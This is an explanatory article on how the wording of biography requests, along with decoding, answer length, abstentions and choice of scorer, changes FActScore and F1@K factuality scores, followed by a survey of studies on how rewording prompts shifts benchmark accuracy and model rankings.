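# How the wording of a biography request changes a language model's output and its factuality score

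## The biography task and how its answers are scored

A language model, the kind of program behind chat systems such as ChatGPT, has learned from a very large body of writing to continue whatever text it receives. A person would see no difference between the requests "Tell me a biography of Marie Curie" and "Give me a biography of Marie Curie", but a model's answers to them can differ in length, in the facts they contain and in how many of those facts are true.

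Researchers use biography requests to measure factuality, meaning how far a model's statements agree with a trusted source. They put each name from a list of people into the same sentence, check the model's answers and average the results into a score. Anyone who treats this score as a property of the model assumes that a different wording would have produced nearly the same number, while ranking models by it assumes only that their order would have stayed the same.

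### Templates, tokens and decoding

A template is a request with a slot for the person's name, such as "Tell me a bio of [name]". Two templates are equivalent if they ask for the same content, length and form, so a good answer to one is also a good answer to the other.

The model processes text as tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a whole common word and sometimes a fragment of a rare one. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A decoding rule picks one, the program adds it to the text, and this repeats until the model produces a token that ends the answer. "Tell" and "Give" are different tokens, so the two requests give the model different inputs.

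Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. Suppose a model has written "She was born in" and gives 1867 a probability of 0.6 and 1868 a probability of 0.3. Greedy decoding writes 1867 every time, while plain sampling writes 1868 in about three runs out of ten. This matters when comparing templates, because a sampled biography changes from run to run even when the request stays the same. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) scores biographies generated with greedy decoding, which removes the deliberate randomness.

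### Why biographies

A script can score the answer to "When was Marie Curie born?" by comparing it with an answer key. Long answers are harder to score because they can mix true and false claims, even within a sentence. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that the average sentence in a ChatGPT biography contained about 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of sentences contained both supported and unsupported pieces. Marking a whole biography, or even a whole sentence, as right or wrong loses most of this detail.

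FActScore is a metric and benchmark that breaks text into small facts and counts how many of them a chosen source supports. The FActScore paper tests it on biographies for practical reasons. Biographies consist largely of dates, positions, works and prizes, which a checker can verify without making subjective judgments. The same request works for people of every nationality, profession and degree of fame. Wikipedia also covers people reasonably well and seldom contradicts itself about them.

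Model-written biographies are unusually dense in checkable claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, counted 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence in them, against 0.03 in model-written stories. They also found that a model's score on biographies does not necessarily predict its score on other long answers, so a biography benchmark is mainly evidence about biographies.

### The FActScore procedure

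Min and colleagues chose people from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, who have a Wikipedia page. They sorted them into four world regions and five frequency bands, which run from under 100 to over 100,000. A person's frequency is their number of mentions in Wikipedia or their number of page views, whichever is larger. They drew evenly from the resulting 20 categories to get 183 people for human marking, so obscure people were as well represented as famous ones. They used a separate set of 500 people for automatic scoring.

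The researchers sent each model the request "Tell me a bio of [entity]" and used the output unchanged. On the *FActScore* PyPI page, where they distribute their software, they give a slightly different version, "Question: Tell me a bio of [entity].", and say that users can substitute their own prompt. The benchmark has therefore never had a single enforced template.

An abstention is a reply in which the model declines to write the biography or says it does not know the person. The 2023 study used rules to filter these out. In the copy of the code on uithub, the generic rule flags a reply only if it begins with "I'm sorry" or contains "provide more", so a reply that opens "I am not familiar with this person" would be counted as a biography. The package also leaves detection off by default, and its PyPI page recommends writing a detector for each model.

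Scoring a biography involves splitting it into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. "He was an American composer, conductor, and musical director" yields four, one for his nationality and one for each of his three occupations. In the human study, InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, drafted the list of facts and annotators revised it. They split 18% of its facts further and merged 34%, so the number of facts depends partly on judgement.

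A second group of annotators checked each fact against English Wikipedia and gave it one of three labels. They marked a fact Supported if Wikipedia confirmed it, and Not-supported if Wikipedia contradicted it or didn't mention it. They marked it Irrelevant if it was about somebody else or depended on an earlier error. For example, if a biography wrongly says that an actress appeared in a television series, the statement that the series is a television series is Irrelevant.

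Scoring by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. It retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and gives them to a language model, known in this role as an LLM judge, along with one atomic fact to label true or false. For each of the three systems in the human study, the best variant's score was within two points of the human score.

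The formula has two levels. For a single biography *y*, factual precision is

f(y) = (atomic facts in y that the source supports) ÷ (all atomic facts in y)

and for a model *M*,

FActScore(M) = the mean of f(y) over the people for whom M writes a biography.

Every fact carries the same weight, so a birth year counts as much as a Nobel Prize. By default, the released software also lowers the score of any answer with fewer than ten facts, a penalty that is not in the formula. It reports the score without this penalty separately, as "init_score".

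### One biography scored by hand

A model might write this about Elin Marsk, an invented botanist with an invented Wikipedia article: "Elin Marsk, born in 1931, was a Danish botanist and illustrator. She taught at Aarhus University. In 1968 she published a flora of Greenland, which won a national book prize."

| Atomic fact | What the article has | Label |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in 1931 | 1931 | Supported |
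| She was Danish | Danish | Supported |
| She was a botanist | Botanist | Supported |
| She was an illustrator | Illustrator | Supported |
| She taught at Aarhus University | Taught in Copenhagen | Not-supported |
| She published a flora of Greenland | The same book | Supported |
| The flora appeared in 1968 | 1966 | Not-supported |
| The flora won a national book prize | No mention of a prize | Not-supported |

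The article supports five of the eight facts, so f(y) = 5/8 = 0.625. The prize may be real, but the procedure counts only facts that the article supports. If the model had stopped after its first sentence, it would have scored 4/4 = 1.0.

The model is then asked about two more people. For one, it writes a long biography in which 36 of 40 facts are supported, a precision of 0.9. For the other, it declines. FActScore excludes the refusal and averages the two precisions: (0.625 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.7625, or 76.3%. Pooling all the facts would give 41/48, or 85.4%, because 40 of the 48 facts come from the long biography. Averaging with the refusal counted as zero would give 50.8%. Someone who recomputes a published score needs to know which of these methods produced it.

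### The 2023 results, and whom they cover

The human-marked scores are now dated, but they remain the reference point for the metric. Min and colleagues tested InstructGPT, ChatGPT, and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine.

| System | People answered about | Facts per biography | Supported share, refusals counted as zero | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.3% | 42.5% |
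| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 50.0% | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI | 90.7% | 40.8 | 64.9% | 71.5% |

The last column can be calculated from the others. ChatGPT's 58.3 is 50.0 divided by 0.858. The other 35.8 of the 85.8 points consist of 27.5 for unsupported facts and 8.3 for irrelevant ones. Irrelevant facts stay in the denominator, so they lower the score.

Models probably don't decline at random, so dividing by the response rate can bias their scores. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the most frequent names to 16% for the rarest, and one would expect a model to decline more often for the rarest names. ChatGPT's response rate of 85.8% means that it answered for 157 of the 183 people and declined for 26. If it had also written about those 26, with the 16% precision it had for the rarest group, its score would have been about 52 instead of 58.3. This is a rough illustration, since the 26 need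 not all have been obscure, but six points is a large difference to result from declining to answer. InstructGPT almost never declined, so its score of 42.5 covers nearly the full list, while ChatGPT's 58.3 covers only the people it answered for.

Newer models differ even more in how often they abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and o4-mini on 1%. Their accuracy over all questions is similar, at 22% and 24% respectively. If abstentions are excluded, as they are in FActScore, their accuracy is about 46% and 24%.

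### Later scorers and F1@K

FActScore measures only precision, which a model can raise by writing less. Later scorers changed the evidence used to check facts, the definition of a fact and the formula for the final score.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator of 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. As Song and colleagues describe it, a language model extracts the claims, rewrites them to replace vague references such as "he" with names, discards those it classifies as irrelevant, and checks the rest against search results. SAFE is part of the LongFact benchmark, whose questions cover many topics besides people. LongFact's requests also encourage long answers. *FactAlign* (2024), following SAFE's procedure, added a sentence to every prompt asking for as many details and examples as possible.

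Song and colleagues objected that FActScore and SAFE extract everything, including opinions and trivia such as "3.2 is a number". Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the details needed to check it. The extractor also receives the neighbouring sentences, so it can fill in names during extraction. VeriScore then checks each claim against up to ten Google results and labels it supported or unsupported. Three annotators compared its claim lists with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time.

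SAFE and VeriScore both report F1@K, which combines precision with a form of recall. Let S be the number of supported facts in an answer, T the number of all extracted facts, and K a target number of supported facts. Then

P = S / T

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0.

Recall here depends only on the number of supported facts relative to K, not on whether they are the facts a good biography should contain. F1@K is the harmonic mean of P and R, which lies closer to the smaller of the two. The Marsk biography has P = 0.625. With K = 5, its recall is 1 and its F1@K is 0.77. With K = 20, these fall to 0.25 and 0.36.

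Every F1@K score therefore needs to be reported with its K. *HalluLens* (2025) gives GPT-4 Turbo's LongFact score as 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. In the same paper, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but an F1@64 of only 73.5, because its answers were short and the recall term lowered its score. Song and colleagues set K for each kind of task to the median number of facts extracted across all the models' answers, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes the same metric with the median number of *supported* claims. Either way, K depends on the pool of models, and Amatya and colleagues found that F1@K changed by more than 0.1 for identical answers when the pool changed. They fixed K at 20 for biographies.

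VeriScore averages over all prompts, so a refusal with no supported claim counts as zero, whereas FActScore would leave it out. VeriScore also calculates F1 for each answer before averaging, which can give a different result from calculating F1 from mean precision and mean recall. For the untrained baseline model in Amatya and colleagues' biography test, mean precision was 0.351 and mean recall was 0.472. The F1 of those two means is 0.403, but the reported F1@K, averaged answer by answer, was 0.370.

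### One name, several tests

Later evaluations use the 2023 list of people but score the answers differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) takes its prompts from FActScore but has another model, o3, list the relevant claims and check them by browsing the web. It reports the share of wrong claims, so lower is better. OpenAI's chart shows 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking with browsing on. xAI also describes FActScore as 500 biography questions on which a lower score is better, and VentureBeat reported 2.97% for xAI's Grok 4.1 model, down from 9.89%. Even subtracted from 100, these figures are not comparable with ChatGPT's 58.3, because the checker and the evidence have changed and OpenAI no longer counts irrelevant claims.

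Sometimes the request changes too. *It's All Training* (2026), which describes a recipe for training language models on synthetic text, reports a FActScore for people and other subjects drawn from 52,183 Wikipedia articles. Its evaluation splits the answers into atomic facts and divides the number of supported facts by the total, much as Min and colleagues did. But instead of "Tell me a bio of", it uses prompts such as "What do you know about Scipio Africanus?"

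## How a change of wording can change a biography's score

No published experiment appears to send "Tell me a bio of [name]" and "Give me a bio of [name]" to the same model, about the same people, and score the answers in the same way. The test would need few resources, and researchers have designed similar ones for other tasks. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) varies "classify" and "label" in a study of needless refusals, and *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) uses three paraphrases of questions about the same entities.

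Work on biographies has mostly treated the wording of the request as unimportant. For example, in *Probing LLM Hallucination from Within*, Lee, Hsu and colleagues (2024) give their request as "Tell me a biography of the [job] [name]", but the examples they print begin "Tell me a bio of the", and they don't compare the two.

*Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison, although one of its two requests asks for something extra. Gong and colleagues sent Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the plain sentence "Tell me a bio of [name]", and then the same sentence followed by an instruction to output information it deemed 80%, 90% or 100% confident. They counted the biographies whose factual precision reached the target. With the added instruction, the share fell from 15.9% to 14.8% at the 80% target and from 5.5% to 3.8% at the 90% target.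 No biography reached 100% with either request. The test covered 183 people, so the counts fell from 29 biographies to 27 and from 10 to 7. Gong and colleagues suggest that the extra instruction may have confused the model, but a difference of two or three biographies is too small to show that. Explicitly asking for accuracy seems to have done little for this model.

All the other evidence on synonyms is indirect. It comes from studies of how models process reworded inputs, mostly multiple-choice questions, and from experiments that used explicit instructions to change the length or content of answers, or the model's refusals.

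### Why synonyms are not identical to a model

Suppose a model replying to "Tell me a bio of Elin Marsk" has written "Elin Marsk was a", and gives "Danish" a probability of 0.41 and "botanist" 0.39 as the next word. If the request began with "Give me" instead, the probabilities might be 0.39 and 0.40. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word, would then write "Danish" in the first answer and "botanist" in the second, even though the probabilities hardly changed. After that, the model continues two different texts, and each new word adds to the difference.

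This can happen at many points in a long answer. If a rewording had a 1% chance of changing the top choice at each token, a 150-token biography would have a 78% chance of changing somewhere (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰). The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows why a rewording can change a biography and leave a one-word answer the same.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes two biographies of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote with greedy decoding. The instructions differed only in the number of words requested, 100 or 200. Both texts open with the same eight words, then one continues with "who has made" and the other with "known for". The shorter biography gives February 2010 as the start of Kakru's term as chief justice in Andhra Pradesh. The longer one adds facts but also changes the year of the appointment to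 2009, which Zhao and colleagues mark as wrong.

Two different biographies of the same person can get the same score, because they can contain the same share of true facts. When scores do differ, the accidental gains and losses largely cancel over several hundred people. A template changes a benchmark score by a large amount only if it moves the scores of many answers in the same direction.

### Two explanations from 2026

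Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, ask why a model doesn't simply treat prompts with the same meaning as the same input. A model converts its input into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and recalculates them at each of its layers. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two such prompts at some layer, and let y be the next token of interest, such as the correct answer. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line near one point, gives

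log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

where g is the gradient, meaning the rate at which the log probability changes as each number in h₀ changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the right-hand side is at most

‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

which is the length of the gradient times the distance between the hidden states. If this product is close to zero, the two prompts must give y nearly the same probability. If it is large, they may or may not.

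Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of the two still rose. They contrast this with an image classifier, in which pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the layers.

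The contrast is weaker than it looks because Liu and Chu scaled every vector to length 1 for the image classifier, so two vectors could be at most 2 apart. A distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors, and some of the growth may only reflect larger numbers in later layers. Also, a large upper bound on the difference in probability doesn't mean the difference is large. Their intervention is better evidence. When they made the two hidden states identical at a chosen layer, the model's sensitivity to wording consistently fell, which indicates that wording affects the output through the gap between those states.

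They also found that swapping one token for a synonym moved the hidden states less than rearranging the tokens did. In a separate comparison on the largest model, typing errors moved the hidden states most, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then paraphrases. By this measure, changing "Tell" to "Give" should be among the mildest edits, and recasting the sentence as "Write [name]'s biography" should be a stronger one.

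In nine of the 11 models they tested, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's logit than the question did. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every token's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a template can affect logits a lot while having little effect on answers.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look instead at how words in the input combine. An interaction is the effect that a set of words has jointly, beyond what its parts contribute. Their example is "green hand", which means a beginner, although neither word does on its own. If v is the model's log-odds for the right answer when it can see only certain words, then

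I(green, hand) = v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither)

The general formula extends this to larger sets, and the effects of all the sets add up to the model's actual score.

Qin and colleagues calculated these effects under pairs of templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" turned a model's right answer into a wrong one. The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Across their data, about half of the sizeable joint effects reversed sign when the answer changed, and only 3–7% stayed much the same. Most were unstable even when the answer did not change.

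An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the model processed two prompts alike. A biography has hundreds of tokens, so an internal change has far more chances to affect the text. However, the decomposition holds for any function, so it shows that the parts changed but not that the model computes with them.

Qin and colleagues measured the average relative change in interactions in 50 open models, on a scale from 0 to 2. It ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Sensitivity was lower in larger models, in models trained to follow instructions, in models that use all their parameters for every token, and when the prompt included worked examples. They found the same pattern on open-ended tasks with paraphrased requests. Changes in wording are therefore likely to affect a benchmark of a small model without instruction training more than a benchmark of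 a large chat model. But neither 2026 study scored a biography, so neither measures the effect in FActScore points.

### Length

If one template produces longer answers than another, the scores can differ even though the model's knowledge is the same, because Min and colleagues found in 2023 that facts later in a biography are less often correct. They thought this was probably because biographies open with widely repeated facts, such as nationality and profession, and because early errors lead to later ones.

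Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on the 183 people from the FActScore study. They kept the request "Tell me a bio of [name]", used greedy decoding, and added an instruction to write around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. Their scorer checks each atomic fact against a Wikipedia page and, if that fails, against one Google search. On 786 facts, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 89.3% of the time, compared with 70.0% for FActScore's own method.

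Factual precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. On 140 subjects that were not people, such as a virus, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

These averages can be used to roughly estimate the precision of the added text alone, assuming that a longer biography is a shorter one with more text at the end and that facts are evenly spread. Words 101 to 200 would then have a precision of 89.9% and words 201 to 500 a precision of 89.4%, so precision would drop after the first hundred words and then stay about level. Between 200 and 500 words, a biography's overall precision falls by about 0.6 points for each extra hundred words, so a template that made a 300-word biography 30 words longer would lower it by about 0.2 points.

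Zhao and colleagues then looked for the cause, starting with error propagation. They wrote each biography as a series of 0s for supported facts and 1s for unsupported ones, and calculated how strongly each value correlated with the value *k* places later. The correlation was about 0.1 between neighbouring facts and close to zero between facts further apart, so an error made another error slightly more likely in the next fact but had no detectable effect after that.

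They also falsified the facts in the first sentence of each biography, for instance by changing a birth date, and had GPT-4o continue from there.

| Part of the biography | Precision with original opening | Precision with altered opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The false opening changed the rest of the biography but left it about as accurate. The average number of facts after the first sentence fell slightly, from 60.4 to 58.6. This is the closest available measurement of how an early change in a biography's text affects what follows.

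Another possibility was that a model becomes less accurate the more text it has already written. To test this, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write a section of varying length on the person's early life or personal life, then a 200-word section on their career. They scored only the career section. Its precision was 92.5% after about 100 words on early life and 92.3% after about 400, and it was marginally higher after longer sections on personal life than after shorter ones.

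The remaining explanation was called facts exhaustion, meaning that a model uses its most reliable knowledge first and falls back on less certain details as it goes on. To test this, GPT-4o wrote about pairs of topics in two ways. It wrote either a separate 400-word answer on each topic or two mixed answers that each gave both topics 200 words, so each topic got 400 words either way. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% with the single-topic answers and 88.3% with the mixed ones. Across the topic pairs, the gain was between 2.3 and 2.9 points. This supports facts exhaustion because both mixed answers could draw on the same best-known 200 words' worth of each topic.

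The measurements come from one 2024 model. The scorer may also account for some of the decline, because a true but obscure detail is harder to confirm with one page and one search, and longer biographies contain more such details. The greatest limitation here is that Zhao and colleagues set the length by explicit instruction, not by synonyms. A model told to write 500 words has to keep going until it reaches that length, while one that writes more after "Give me" than after "Tell me" has no set length to reach and may stop when it runs out of facts it can state reliably.

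Longer output is not always worse. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions and replaced a request for a "SHORT" supporting quotation with a request for one that backs every point of the claim. Quotations became 1.27 times as long on average, and the share of claims with full support rose by 11.3 percentage points.

Length affects F1@K and precision differently, because F1@K also rewards the number of supported facts. Suppose that every biography from template A contains 30 facts, of which 60% are supported, and every biography from template B contains 40, of which 55% are supported.

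| | Template A | Template B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 30 | 40 |
| Supported facts | 18 | 22 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| F1@20 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| F1@40 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Template A has higher precision and a slightly higher F1@20, but B has a higher F1@40. When the number of supported facts S is at most K, F1@K = 2S / (T + K), where T is the total number of facts. With K = 20, A scores 36/50. B has 22 supported facts, so its recall is capped at 1 and the two extra facts don't increase it. At K = 21, B already scores higher than A. B only adds ten facts, four of them correct, but someone who reported just one of these scores could conclude that the model is more factual with A or with B, depending on the score they chose.

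### Abstention

Because FActScore leaves out refusals, a template that changes how often a model declines also changes which people the average covers. Suppose a model is asked about 100 people, half well-known and half obscure, and its biographies have a precision of 80% for the well-known half and 20% for the obscure half.

| Template's effect | Biographies written | FActScore | Refusals counted as zero |
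|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers for everyone | 100 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Model declines 5 obscure people | 95 | 51.6% | 49.0% |
| Model declines 30 obscure people | 70 | 62.9% | 44.0% |

With 30 refusals, the total precision is 50 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.2 = 44. Dividing by the 70 biographies gives 62.9%, and dividing by all 100 people gives 44%. The same refusals therefore raise the score by 13 points or lower it by six, depending on the divisor, though the model's knowledge hasn't changed. Just five extra refusals add 1.6 points to FActScore, several times the 0.2 points estimated above for 30 extra words. The size of the effect depends on the gap in precision between known and obscure people, and will be smaller for a model that does well on both.

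Instructions can change how often a model refuses to answer. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) controls refusal rates through small changes to how strongly the prompt encourages refusal and how many of its worked examples end in a refusal. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, whose developers changed the prompt so that the model Gemma 4 would stop deflecting questions. Failures through refusal then fell from 27 to 7, but failures through unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55. A biography template that discourages refusals would probably have a similar effect, and the additional answers would be about the people the model has the least information on.

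Both of those prompts explicitly address refusal, unlike "Tell me" and "Give me". A synonym could still change whether the model refuses in borderline cases, where it is about as likely to begin with "I'm sorry" as with the person's name. The first few tokens largely determine whether it goes on to write a biography, so a small shift in their probabilities can be enough to change the outcome.

Wording can also affect whether the scorer detects a refusal. *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (2024) includes a reply to "Write a biography of Serena Tideman" that begins "I'm sorry" and asks the user to "provide more context". FActScore's generic rule would catch this refusal, but could miss it if another template led the model to word it differently.

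### Choice of facts and off-topic facts

A biography's factual precision can depend on which parts of a person's life it covers, even when the requested length stays the same. In Zhao and colleagues' data, GPT-4o's precision was 88.3% when it was asked for 200 words each on early life and career. It was 2.9 points lower, at 85.4%, when the request replaced career with personal life.

A synonym might cause a milder version of this. "Bio" is also the usual word for the short professional profile on an employer's website, while "biography" suggests a life story from birth. Asking for a "bio" might therefore produce more about positions and prizes, and asking for a "biography" more about childhood and family, but nobody seems to have tested this.

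A single word in the request can set the theme of a whole biography. Lee and colleagues wanted biographies that a model would have to make up, so they paired names it did not recognise with false occupations. Asked about "the publisher Ra Jong-yil", Llama 2 described the founder of a major book fair with a passion for literature. *Integrative Decoding* (2024) asks for five major achievements of a computer scientist, where earlier work had left the choice and number of facts open. The stated aim is to make comparisons fairer. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) changes the request further by surrounding "Tell me a bio of" with instructions to be concise and leave out anything uncertain, so its request is no longer equivalent to the original.

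Off-topic facts also lower FActScore. In the 2023 study they were most common in PerplexityAI's output, at 14.8% of the total, often because the system copied search results that had little to do with the person. Models without instruction training may keep writing after they finish a biography. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) cuts the text where a new biography or a heading such as "References" begins, so that the extra text doesn't count as error. A template that changes how a model formats its answer could change where the text is cut.

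Shared names can also lead a model to include facts about the wrong person. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) uses a set of ambiguous names and retrieves five Wikipedia passages for each, so the model has to work out who is meant. Including the person's occupation in the prompt template helps with this, but replacing "tell" with a synonym does not. The problem is probably minor for current chat models. Zhao and colleagues dropped the relevance check from their scorer because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers.

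### What to record for each template

A single score cannot separate these causes. In the 2023 automatic evaluation, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had comparable factual precision, but GPT-4 wrote 61 facts per biography and abstained 12% of the time, while ChatGPT wrote 37 and abstained 16% of the time. Min and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of facts with FActScore. An evaluator comparing two templates on one model should likewise record the length in words, the number of atomic facts, the number of supported facts and whether the model abstained, and should keep these figures for each template and person as well as the averages.

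If the abstention rates differ, the evaluator can rescore both templates on only the people for whom both produced a biography. In the invented case with 30 refusals, the template with no refusals also scores 62.9% on the remaining 70 people, so abstention caused the whole gap.

If the fact counts differ, comparing precision over the first 20 facts of each biography can help show whether length explains the difference in scores. A gap that appears only in later facts suggests that it does. If the fact counts and refusals match but the scores differ, sorting the facts by subject can show whether one template produces more facts about early life and the other more about career.

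These comparisons require the same scorer throughout. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) separates the prompt that produces an answer from the prompt that instructs the LLM judge, because changing the judge's prompt changes how answers are scored, not the model's behaviour. If length, refusals and subject matter all match and a small gap in scores remains, it may just be variation between runs or inconsistent judging.

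## How far rewording moves scores and rankings on other benchmarks

Researchers have reworded the questions or instructions of many benchmarks. Accuracy moved by tens of points in some studies and by less than one point in others. Much of this disagreement arises because the studies scored answers in different ways, counted different changes as rewordings, and reported either averages or worst cases. For someone deciding whether one wording is enough, the most useful tests change only the words and use a scorer that accepts any correct phrasing. In those tests, average scores mostly moved by a few points or less, but the answers to many individual questions changed.

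### Early tests of format and wording

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of the prompt in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote each of 53 tasks, in which the model picks from a fixed set of answers, in 10 formats that differed in capitalization, separators, spacing and option labels. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points.

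Changing the format also changed how models ranked. In comparisons of the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, when one model led by at least two points with one format, the other led by at least two points with a different format about 14% of the time. In most of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions for 39 tasks. For 25 of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the paraphrases and an annotator removed the faulty ones, which left about 240 per task on one benchmark and 175 on another. For the other 14, they used paraphrases that people had written. They tested 16 open models on 100 examples per instruction, which produced about 6.5 million answers, and ran a smaller test on four OpenAI models.

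On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. This result describes only the most extreme of the 28,680 pairs that 240 paraphrases form, so Kendall's W, a measure of overall agreement, is more informative. It is 1 if every instruction ranks the models identically and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on LMENTRY, a set of simple word puzzles, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on a set of harder tasks from BIG-bench. On the BIG-bench tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the key exactly.

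They also measured the effect of changing a single word. Five of these edits replace one request verb with another, as "Give" might replace "Tell" in a biography request. They change "create" to "write", "create" to "generate", "compose" to "write", "produce" to "write", and "generate" to "provide". Testing the five edits on 16 models gives 80 average effects, of which 50 were no larger than 2 points and 60 were no larger than 5. The largest was 27 points, for Falcon-7B when "write" replaced "compose".

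Changing the words that state the puzzle's condition had a larger effect. In instructions to write a word without a certain letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" raised Flan-T5-XL's accuracy by 46 points and lowered Flan-T5-large's by 28. Small samples probably exaggerate some of these swings. The accuracies Mizrahi and colleagues report for this puzzle are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests that it has one item for each letter of the alphabet. Each item would then be worth almost four points.

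### A flaw in the models or in the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of this sensitivity came from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with greedy decoding, using 12 templates that GPT-4o had paraphrased from the originals. The templates varied the instruction, how they asked for a response and how they labelled the options. They scored the results twice, once with each benchmark's usual automatic rule and once with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which saw the question, the correct answer and the model's response.

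The usual scoring method for multiple-choice questions was log-likelihood. The program compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and picks the option with the highest, without having the model write an answer. If a template makes the model likely to begin with "The correct answer is", all the options can have low probabilities at the start of the response, and small differences between them decide the result.

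On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 0.28 across the templates with log-likelihood scoring. With the judge it was 0.005, or half a percentage point. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 0.17 for the judged scores. This must be a mistake, since 12 scores with that range have a standard deviation of at least 0.035.)

Rankings also became steadier. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two templates, which is 1 if the order is the same and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

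| Benchmark | Rigid scoring, four open models | LLM judge, same four models | LLM judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

On MATH, the correlation was 0.96 with either the rule-based scorer or the judge. This supports the argument, because the rule-based scorer for MATH already recognises equivalent expressions.

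The last column overstates how stable rankings are among similar models. Adding the three commercial models raises the correlation because they score well above the open ones, and rewording is less likely to reverse wide gaps. Among the four open models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the correlation on GPQA Diamond was only 0.50 even with the judge.

The ARC-Challenge scores give a rough idea of how large a lead a model needs to keep its rank when the prompt is reworded. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 82.8% across the templates and Ministral-8B 83.5%, each with a standard deviation of about one point. If the two scores vary independently and follow a normal distribution, Llama would score higher than Ministral with about 30% of templates. Gemma-2 averaged 90.3%, more than four points above the next open model, and would stay ahead with almost any template.

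Of the six benchmarks, SimpleQA is the closest to a biography test, since the model answers short factual questions in its own words. On the judged scores, its rankings had a correlation of 0.81 across templates, the lowest of the six.

Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, using one model per benchmark and all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, all 12 answers received the same verdict. The share ranged from 52% on GPQA Diamond to 88% on SimpleQA. They take this as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness, but the verdict still differed between templates on 27% of the questions. A question that a model always gets wrong also counts as agreement, which probably raises the share on SimpleQA, since that benchmark is hard even for newer models.

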